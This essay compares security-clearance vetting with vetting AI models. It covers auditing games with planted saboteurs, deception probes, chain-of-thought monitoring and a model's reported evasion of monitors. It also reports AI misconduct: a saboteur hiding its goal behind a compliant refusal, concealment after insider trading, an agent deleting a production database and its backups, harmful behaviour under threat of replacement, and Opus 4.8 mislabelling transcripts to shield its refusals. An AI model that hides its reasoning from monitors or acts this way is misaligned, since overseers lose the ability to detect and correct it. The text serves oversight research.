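All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these figures do not measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a sound model. Treutlein and colleagues ran a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on two sound models and three that they had trained to sabotage the company's work by, for example, deleting data or breaking code. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models had been trained for sabotage then had two hours to examine the results.

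He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each of the others. Tossing a coin for each model would have had a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so this is reasonable evidence that the audit works on such models. However, two sound models are far too few to measure a false-positive rate.

The automated auditor on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two and had usually scored them correctly. But they made little difference to averages over thousands of conversations, and the auditor left them out of its summary. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. The test was also easy, because nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

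Planted goals have a great advantage over known spies as evidence because the researchers know the truth about every model. But they may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a short period of extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas a goal that emerged over all of training might be more diffuse. The auditor in an auditing game also has good reason to expect something to find.

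Auditing agents have found behaviours in real models that nobody planted. Anthropic's agents noticed several unusual ones in its Claude 4 models, including a tendency the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But there is no list of a real model's hidden goals to check the results against, so we can't count how many the agents missed.

### How a deception probe works

An audit takes time, whereas a probe can check each answer as the model produces it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as deception. They usually instruct the model to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others, and record its activations each time. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one of the simplest kinds, which takes the average activations for deceptive answers and subtracts the average for honest ones:

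w = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest).

Suppose a model produced only two activations per answer instead of thousands. If honest answers average (2, 5) and deceptive ones average (6, 3), then w, the deceptive average minus the honest one, is (4, −2). To score a new answer, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in w and adds the results. An answer with activations (5, 3) scores 4 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 14, and one with (3, 5) scores 4 × 3 − 2 × 5 = 2. The honest average scores −2 and the deceptive average scores 18. With a threshold halfway between them, at 8, the probe flags the first answer as deceptive and passes the second.

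Researchers often score probes by AUC, which is the same measure as the polygraph's accuracy index (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect test).

Probes can do well on the kind of deception they were trained to detect, but less well on others. For example, a probe that detects invented facts might not detect when a model leaves out an important one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single all-purpose probe improved AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but this choice relied on hindsight. Their experiments with artificial data suggest that an organisation could get the same benefit if it knew in advance which type of deception to expect, which is hard to know when looking for an unknown goal.

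Natarajan and colleagues also report that existing probes sometimes flag honest answers. Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many of them when a model handles many tasks. Suppose a model completes 54,218 tasks and deceives someone in 34 of them. A probe that catches 95 per cent of deceptions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest tasks would flag about 32 deceptive tasks and 542 honest ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged tasks that are deceptive, would be 32 ÷ 574, or about 6 per cent.

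A developer can cope with this more easily than an agency that polygraphs its staff, because the developer can have another model examine each flagged task within minutes. OpenAI now combines classifiers that read activations with several stages of automated investigation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company halts the process.

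### Deception or its usual companions

The polygraph responds to fear, which often accompanies lying but also occurs without it. A probe may likewise detect something that merely accompanies deception in the examples researchers trained it on.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence of this. Probes trained only on plainly worded examples learned shortcuts that failed after trivial changes in style. Adding examples in just four other styles produced probes that also worked on styles not in their training data, so they must have detected something beyond wording.

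But the probes mainly detected whether the model was working under an instruction to deceive. They reacted even when its answer happened to be correct, and could not distinguish a successful deception from a failed one. Natarajan and colleagues think such probes capture an intention to deceive. They found that the pair of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in how well their probes worked.

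If probes work as claimed, they detect what a vetting officer would like to detect, a deceptive intent that may not show in the answer. But when a model lies on request, the probe may be responding to the instruction rather than the intent. A model with a hidden goal would deceive without being told to. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore trained probes on instructed models in 2025 and tested them in scenarios where a model deceived spontaneously, such as one about insider trading. This is a better test than asking for more lies, although a few scenarios cannot represent every motive a model might have.

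*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives a second reason for caution. Its experiments detected deception from a model's activations and also tried to control it by changing them. Success at one did not always come with success at the other. An activation pattern can therefore be a good sign of deception without causing it, and a model might lose the pattern while continuing to deceive.

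### Reading the chain of thought

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a goal that its behaviour doesn't, as it did with one of Anthropic's saboteurs. In a test, an employee demanded that the saboteur release another AI model without authorisation. It checked the rules and rightly refused, so it would have passed if judged only on its behaviour. But in its reasoning, it mentioned a "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might earn it the freedom to do more damage later.

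In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads this reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. OpenAI measured this with 13 evaluations. In some, OpenAI gave the model a hint and checked whether the monitor could detect from the reasoning that the hint had changed the answer. Others tested whether the monitor could detect that the model had cheated on a programming task.

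It scored monitors by multiplying the share of real cases they caught by the share of innocent cases they passed. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but passes no innocent ones, so it scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Asking the model afterwards whether it had done anything "sketchy" also helped, mainly because its new chain of thought revealed more than its direct answers. Monitors did badly on one task about sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear.

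*Monitoring monitorability*, the paper on this work, argues that for most practical purposes a chain of thought is good enough if it lets a monitor recognise harmful behaviour, even if it is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. A model that needs to write out its steps to solve a hard problem will tend to leave signs of such behaviour in the text, much as someone planning a complicated fraud may need notes.

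### What happens when training penalises bad intentions

A developer who penalises a model for planning to cheat in its reasoning may teach it to hide the plan. Training rewards a model for some outputs and makes those outputs more likely. If the grader, the program that assigns the rewards, lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can score higher by cheating less or by cheating just as much without mentioning it. Training can reinforce either behaviour. If the model learns the second, it still cheats, but the developer can no longer see evidence of this in its reasoning.

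Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that this can happen. Pilots responded to a similar incentive when they hid depression to keep their medical certificates. OpenAI has since had a policy against letting graders judge the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models. The grader scores the result, and the developer reads the reasoning separately.

This policy is hard to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders were accidentally shown the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other released models. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, and "RL" for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards.) OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

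An outside reviewer mostly agreed, writing in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He still worried that training had suppressed rare statements. For example, a model might have mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand affected training episodes, received a lower score each time, and learned to stop mentioning it. OpenAI's general measure of monitorability might not have changed as a result. He put the chance that training had suppressed signs of misaligned goals in this way at perhaps 3 per cent.

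Redwood Research also reports that Anthropic made the same mistake, exposing the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 per cent of training episodes. Avoiding this mistake might not be enough, because training on final answers can also change how a model reasons. Developers also sometimes train new models on text from older ones, so a habit of leaving things out could pass from one model to the next.

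### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning as a safety advantage. A model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. That advantage shrank considerably with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026.

OpenAI's announcement, *Safety overview* (2026), stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. The longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease "substantial". To measure how well models could control their chains of thought, OpenAI gave them problems along with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent,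 GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. When OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

Most of the loss in monitorability came from Astra often writing little or no reasoning before it answered. When its reasoning was as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, much of the difference disappeared. But on some medical questions, Astra changed its answer because of information OpenAI had added, and gave a different, plausible explanation in its reasoning.

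OpenAI is fairly confident that graders did not significantly penalise Astra's reasoning directly. The change coincided with Astra's growing ability to solve problems without writing out any steps. A developer can therefore avoid grading the chain of thought and still learn less from it, because the model no longer needs to write as much.

OpenAI also told Astra to evade monitoring, and the model sometimes succeeded. Monitors that could see its actions did much better than those that could see only its reasoning. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the company thinks the danger is largely confined to harmful tasks that need little written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the report, calls this confidence unjustified.

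OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model was better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 real programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the count could also be lower because the monitor is worse at detecting Astra's misbehaviour. To explain the whole difference, it would have to miss about half of the misbehaviour it would have caught in GPT-5.6 Sol. Missing that much seems unlikely for acts such as deleting a user's data, which are visible without the model's reasoning, and Astra's actions on their own were somewhat easier to monitor than its predecessor's. It is more plausible for misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake, such as deliberately doing poor research.

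Some experts worry more about the models that will follow. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly and may let a model do more thinking before it writes anything. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But several experts fear that other companies will copy the technique and take it further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

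If future models decline in the same way, OpenAI expects to soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations. These would work even when a model writes nothing, but Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training a model against measurements of its internals, like training against its chain of thought, makes it substantially harder to monitor. A developer that wants to keep trusting a probe therefore can't use it in training, even after the probe has found a fault.

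## Which parts of personnel vetting carry over to AI models

An agency considering an AI model for work on sensitive documents can test the model's behaviour, search its training data and read its reasoning, but the agency must still decide what access to allow. Governments have made such decisions about people for decades, and some researchers propose reusing parts of the vetting process for AI models. However, many of its checks rely on facts about people that are not true of a model.

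### Comparing human and AI insiders

Martin and Mercer compare human and AI insiders by five main characteristics:

- *Intentionality* is how far an insider knowingly does something illicit and harmful. A model's equivalent could lie in its design or its instructions, or it could emerge without anyone having put it there.
- *External influence* is how far someone else directs the insider, as Cuban intelligence directed Ana Montes. An attacker can direct a model by feeding it instructions.
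- *Covertness* is how well the insider hides. An AI insider may be harder to detect because it works faster than people do and may have learned from every known insider case.
- *Timing* is whether the harmful tendency developed before or after the insider joined. A hostile state could arrange for an organisation to acquire a model with the fault already in it, or a sound model could go wrong in use.
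- *Access* is what the insider can legitimately reach. Models tend to have more of it than employees, because organisations use them to process large volumes of data. A model might also persuade a manager to extend its permissions by claiming that it could not do its job without them.

Martin and Mercer concede that none of the usual checks on job applicants has a direct equivalent for AI models, but they suggest some analogies. The nearest thing to a CV is a *model card*, a document that describes a model's purpose, intended users and test results. Models currently have no criminal record, but a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep a register of their wrongdoing. The place where a developer designed and trained a model is a little like an applicant's nationality. The closest match for debts and suspicious associates is the data the model learned from and the values its developer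 instilled afterwards.

Governments already take a model's origin into account. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the legal think tank LawAI. Clearance adjudicators worry about an applicant's foreign relatives because a foreign state might threaten those relatives. A model's origin matters instead because it is evidence about who had the opportunity to tamper with its training.

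### A proposal to treat models like cleared staff

In a June 2026 memorandum to the US government, Pistillo and colleagues, from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, point out that AI models already run on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, who can build agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

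Most American rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an agency's insider-threat programme may not cover its AI models. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a model might therefore pose a greater risk than an employee with the same access, because the agency has a programme to monitor the employee.

They recommend that agencies test each model under hostile conditions in the setting where they plan to use it, monitor it for as long as it has access, and add controls that would prevent harm even if the model evaded the tests and monitoring. The rules should state which behaviours disqualify a model. When a model shows one of these behaviours, the agency should contain it, revoke its permissions and formally review the case. The agency would then keep checking that the model is reliable instead of deciding this once at purchase, a change similar to the one continuous vetting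 made for people.

The memorandum does not say which behaviours should disqualify a model, and the list would be hard to write. Suppose a model lies about its own actions once in 10,000 tasks, and the rules disqualify any model that does so even once. A tester who runs 100 tasks has a 1 per cent chance of catching a lie. One who runs 10,000 tasks has a chance of

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The rule would therefore punish developers who test thoroughly. When vetting people, adjudicators avoid this problem by weighing how serious, frequent and recent the conduct was. An agency could weigh the same factors for a model, and it could measure frequency far more precisely than it can for an employee.

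### "Functionally indistinguishable"

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. This is a fair description of the harm itself. CISA defines insider threat to include harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so an AI model could do such harm without intending anything.

An AI agent at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* The company would have lost the same data if a resentful employee had deleted it.

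Martin and Mercer doubt that language models intend to deceive. They discuss an experiment in which a model acted on an insider tip about a share deal, although it had information that its managers disapproved of insider trading, and then hid its reasons from its manager. They suggest that the disapproval did not affect how the model pursued its stated goal of making money, because the model did not infer, as most people would, that it is best to do what management says.

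This explains the trade better than it explains the concealment. If the disapproval made no difference to the model, it is hard to see why the model hid its reasons. It might have been imitating how people in its training text behave after an illegal trade, or protecting its plan. These two explanations predict different behaviour in other situations, so more experiments could help decide between them.

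Preventing harm requires acting on its cause. A flood and an arsonist can both destroy an archive, but better drainage won't stop the arsonist. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that AI models themselves are functionally indistinguishable from human personnel. That does not follow from the similar damage models and people can do, and it would be a poor guide to which safeguards will work on models.

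### What governments have done

In May 2026, the month before the memorandum, the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guidance warns that governance designed for people does not always work for AI agents. It says that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that an attacker who takes over an agent can use it as an insider threat. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

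On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum directing US national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that the systems they use must be "robust, steerable, controllable". The memorandum is also meant to protect AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

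The defence act for fiscal 2026 contains the nearest thing to a vetting procedure for AI models. By June 2027, the Pentagon must complete a framework for assessing them, including testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Another section requires security standards against insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering, according to Apollo Research's summary of the act. These standards seem aimed mainly at people who might corrupt a model, so they address only part of the danger that a model might develop a bad goal by itself.

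A proposal for the next defence act also focuses on the companies. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), by a Texas congressman, proposes an assessment of insider threats and voluntary guidance for some of the Pentagon's AI contractors. Congress had not passed the act by 17 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

CISA helped write the May guidance but did not extend its own insider-threat guide in the same way. Its September revision of the guide added material on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide does not yet cover insider risk created by AI systems themselves. The government's main guide on insider threats therefore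 still had the gap that Pistillo and colleagues described in June.

Google calls AI agents "potential insider threats" in a framework for businesses, according to *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'* (Rowe, 2026).

### Human measures and their counterparts

A vetting measure is worth copying only if the reason it works on people also applies to AI models.

| Human measure | Why it works on people | Nearest AI counterpart | Does the reason still hold? |
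|---|---|---|---|
| CV and references | Former employers saw the applicant's past work | Model card; reports from earlier users | Partly: the developer usually writes the card |
| Criminal record | An independent authority recorded past conduct | Public register of incidents | Yes for the same version, less for later ones |
| Nationality and foreign ties | A foreign state may use loyalty or threats | Who built the model and could alter it | Partly: tampering is possible, threats to family are not |
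| Checks on debts and secrets | Need or fear makes a person easier to recruit | Attempts to manipulate the model in tests | No, but testers can measure weakness to manipulation directly |
| Polygraph | Lying often causes fear, which affects the body | Probes that read activations | No: a probe needs its own evidence that it works |
| Psychological assessment | Some traits last and affect conduct | Tests of behaviour in many situations | Only if the model's tendencies are stable |
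| Continuous vetting | Trouble often leaves records before a betrayal | Monitoring of actions and reasoning | Yes for actions, though there may be little warning |
| Colleagues' reports | Colleagues notice changes and have their own motives | A different model that checks the work | Only if the two models do not share the fault |
| Deterrence | People fear prison and the loss of a career | Threat of shutdown or retraining | Doubtful |
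| Suspension of access | A person without access can do less harm | Withdrawal of permissions from every copy | Yes |
| Two-person rule | Two people seldom share the same bad intent | Approval by a person or a different model | Not if a copy approves the action |

Measures that limit access carry over best because they don't depend on why an insider might do harm. American officials discussing AI agents in October 2026 favoured this approach. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said he would not give an agent his own privileges. He doubted that agencies had enough staff to keep a person involved at every step, but an official from Customs and Border Protection said a person must always be involved.

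Monitoring also carries over well, since a computer can record everything an AI agent does at work, but organisations have to set up the recording. According to FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, a Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency bulletin reported that 44 per cent of organisations surveyed could see little or nothing of what their AI agents were doing.

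### No independent biography

A background investigation is useful partly because much of the information comes from people with no stake in the result. When Nora Feld applied for a clearance, her bank had a record of her debts and her former flatmate knew about her foreign friend, and neither stood to gain if she got the job.

A new AI model has no such past. Almost everything that has happened to it took place inside the company that wants to sell it. The developer chose its training data, decided which answers to reward, ran most of the tests and wrote the model card, and it stands to make money if the model passes. Feld's parents also shaped her, but they did not run her investigation or get paid if she passed.

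Even an honest company may keep adjusting a model until it passes the company's own tests, and so remove the behaviour the tests measure without removing its cause. Martin and Mercer also object that technology companies fund much of the research on AI safety, which they compare to tobacco companies funding research on smoking.

On the other hand, a developer's records of a model are far more complete than an agency's records of an applicant, which don't include everything the applicant has read. An outside investigator with full access to a model's training data and logs could learn more about how its behaviour developed than a clearance investigator learns about a person. But most buyers see only the model card. An agency that wanted the equivalent of a background investigation would have to insist on seeing the records or on having an outside body examine them.

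The developer can also try to correct a fault it finds in a model, whereas a security agency that discovers a bad motive in an applicant can only turn the applicant away.

### Nothing to lose

Robert Hanssen said he would not have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. He had a career, a family and his freedom to lose. A model has none of these, and developers do not know whether it would treat shutdown or retraining as a loss.

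If threats did influence a model, they might make its behavior worse. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, the threat of replacement alone led some models to behave harmfully. A person who fears prison can usually avoid it by behaving well, but a model that learns it will be replaced may have no way to prevent it, because developers replace well-behaved models too.

Punishment in training differs from deterrence because a low score changes the model whether or not the model anticipates it. But punishment may teach the model to hide its lies, as can happen when graders penalise the chain of thought.

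Martin and Mercer aim deterrence at people rather than at the model. An organisation could try to persuade hostile states and criminals that it would detect and expose any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider. As in personnel vetting, the people being deterred can fear failure and exposure. But deterrence offers no protection against a goal that arose by accident in training, because there is no attacker to deter.

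### When an update changes the model

A clearance covers one person, who usually changes gradually. The model that an agency tested in March may behave differently in April under the same name, because the developer has trained it further. Martin and Mercer warn that new training data may influence a model's goals or outputs, and that the risk grows if an upgrade gets less scrutiny than the original.

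The agency can change a model's behaviour too, by giving it new instructions, tools or data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent handle purchasing and checks its permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can now alter contracts and approve payments. The initial check could not have revealed the danger, which came from later changes around the agent.

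An agency can know when a model is due for an update and hold back the new version until it has repeated the tests, whereas nobody could have scheduled an examination for the week the Germanwings co-pilot fell ill. Automated tests also take far less time than a background investigation. But customers won't know when to retest if a developer updates a model on its own servers without telling them, so a contract would have to require notice.

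Retesting after each update would still miss changes that have no date, such as the gradual editing of a model's instructions.

### One test result for one model

Suppose an agency tests a single model for a hidden bad goal. The test catches 80 per cent of bad models and wrongly flags 16 per cent of sound ones, as the strict polygraph did with spies and loyal staff in the National Research Council's example. What a flag means depends on the *prior*, the chance that the model is bad before anyone tests it. If the prior is 1 in 1,000, a flag means about a 0.5 per cent chance that the model is bad, just as a failed polygraph did for an employee. If the prior is 1 in 5, the chance is

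(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.16) = 0.16 ÷ 0.288 ≈ 56 per cent.

With that higher prior, a pass still leaves a chance of

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.84) = 0.04 ÷ 0.712 ≈ 6 per cent.

| Prior chance that the model is bad | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 20 | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 5 | 56% | 6% |
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 19% |

A flagged model is more likely bad than sound only if the prior probability that it is bad is above 1 in 6. Two experts with different priors could therefore agree about the test and its result but disagree about whether the model is probably safe.

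Nobody knows the prior, meaning how common hidden disloyalty is among people or hidden goals are among AI models. For spies, known cases at least show that the trait exists and give a minimum number. There is no similar count for AI models, because nobody has a confirmed list of any real model's hidden goals. Older models are also a poor guide to new ones, since there are only a few leading developers and each changes its training methods from one model to the next. In experiments with planted goals, the researchers choose how many models have them, so those experiments can measure a test's sensitivity but not the prior.

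People also disagree about which goals to count, so an agency has to specify the goal it fears for a prior to be meaningful. Flattery, cheating on hard tasks and escaping human control are all goals that a developer might not have intended. Martin and Mercer cite research that found sycophantic tendencies in nearly all mainstream language models, so the prior for flattery is high, but the prior for a plan to escape may be very low.

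The agency can still decide without knowing the prior. It might accept a 6 per cent chance of a hidden goal in a model that will only sort routine enquiries, but even 0.02 per cent may be too high for a model that will control a weapon.

### Thousands of tests with one blind spot

Martin and Mercer note that language models suit repeated testing because they do not tire. Repetition reduces the errors that come from chance. If a test missed 20 per cent of bad models purely at random, a second run would reduce the misses to 4 per cent and a third to less than 1 per cent.

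But repetition does not help if the model recognises the scenario every time, or if its goal concerns a subject the test does not cover. If every miss has one of these causes, a thousand runs will miss the same 20 per cent of bad models as a single run.

The agency would learn more from a different kind of test. Suppose it adds a search of the training data with the same error rates, and the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. With a prior of 1 in 5, two flags raise the chance that the model is bad to 86 per cent, and two passes lower it to 1.4 per cent. These figures are the best the agency could hope for, because real tests are unlikely to be fully independent. A subtle goal may be hard to find by any method.

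### One error in every copy

The strict polygraph in the National Research Council's example leaves 2 spies among thousands of loyal colleagues. Now suppose the agency replaces its staff with 10,000 copies of one model, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden bad goal. The average number of bad workers the test misses is the same:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 2.

Despite this average, the agency will almost certainly have no bad copies. But there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that the model is bad and passes the test. All 10,000 copies would then have the same goal, so there would be no loyal colleague among them who might notice.

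Copies also weaken the two-person rule, which relies on the partners having independent intentions. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a bad goal, the chance that two copies both have it is also 1 in 1,000, rather than the 1 in a million it would be if their goals were independent. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, as colleagues do. This should help, but developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may share some faults.

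Copies of a model do not always act alike, because each receives different information and the model's output varies from run to run. For example, only some of the OpenAI agents that used the unauthorised channel joined the attack on Hugging Face. A shared goal might therefore be visible in only some copies at first, giving monitors a chance to notice it.

Because copies of a model share a design, an agency that finds a bad goal in one copy knows that the others probably have it and can withdraw them all at once, whereas an agency that catches one spy still has to find any others. A false alarm is also easier to accept than with staff, since no innocent person loses a career. But withdrawing a model on which thousands of tasks depend is expensive, so managers would have a strong reason to explain away a warning, as polygraph examiners did with Aldrich Ames.

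### Whether models have loyalties or motives

Some critics would reject the comparison with personnel vetting altogether, because words such as "loyalty" and "motive" describe people. Martin and Mercer take this objection seriously. They write that language models are indifferent to truth rather than dishonest, because they neither know nor care whether their output is true. They also find the idea of a model's personality somewhat dubious, because a model's behaviour depends so heavily on its instructions. Biologists learned more than a century ago to be cautious about attributing human traits to animals, and the same caution seems sensible with AI.

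Describing a model wrongly can also lead an agency to choose the wrong remedy. If officials think of a faulty model as a disgruntled employee, they may try to improve its morale. Martin and Mercer suggest that some models might become more trustworthy if told they are happy, loyal employees. Such an instruction might change a model's output, but so might many other instructions, and an attacker could replace it.

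An agency can predict behaviour without knowing whether there is a mind behind it, just as a mechanic can warn a driver that a car pulls to the left when it brakes on a wet road. Martin and Mercer similarly suggest that researchers might find statistical links between the distinctive characteristics of different AI models and later harmful behaviour. Vetting would then require only that models have stable tendencies.

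The evidence that AI models have stable tendencies is mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled transcripts far more often when the correct label would have helped developers train away ethical refusals than when the incentive was reversed. This pattern was regular enough for a tester to use in predicting the model's behaviour. In other experiments, a detail as small as the AI's name changed how often a model misbehaved. If many such details matter, a tendency that testers measure in one setting may not carry over to the setting where the model is deployed.

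Describing a model as having a goal can help researchers identify which details should matter. Past results show only that Opus 4.8 mislabelled certain transcripts. If it was trying to protect future models' ethical refusals, it might also mislead a developer in a different task where doing so would have the same effect. Researchers can test that prediction. "Goal" is a useful description if the prediction keeps succeeding, whether or not the model experiences wanting anything, but researchers should drop the description if the prediction fails.

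The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "goal misalignment" in roughly this practical way. In August 2026 an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Directorate (2026) classed this as an agent achieving its task in a way the user had not intended, without needing to decide whether the assistant had been disloyal to anyone.

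Blame is harder to separate from questions about the mind. A spy can go to prison, but Martin and Mercer note that nobody has settled whether an AI system can be accountable, or who should be accountable in its place. Calling a model's failure a betrayal could distract from the company that trained it and the official who gave it access.
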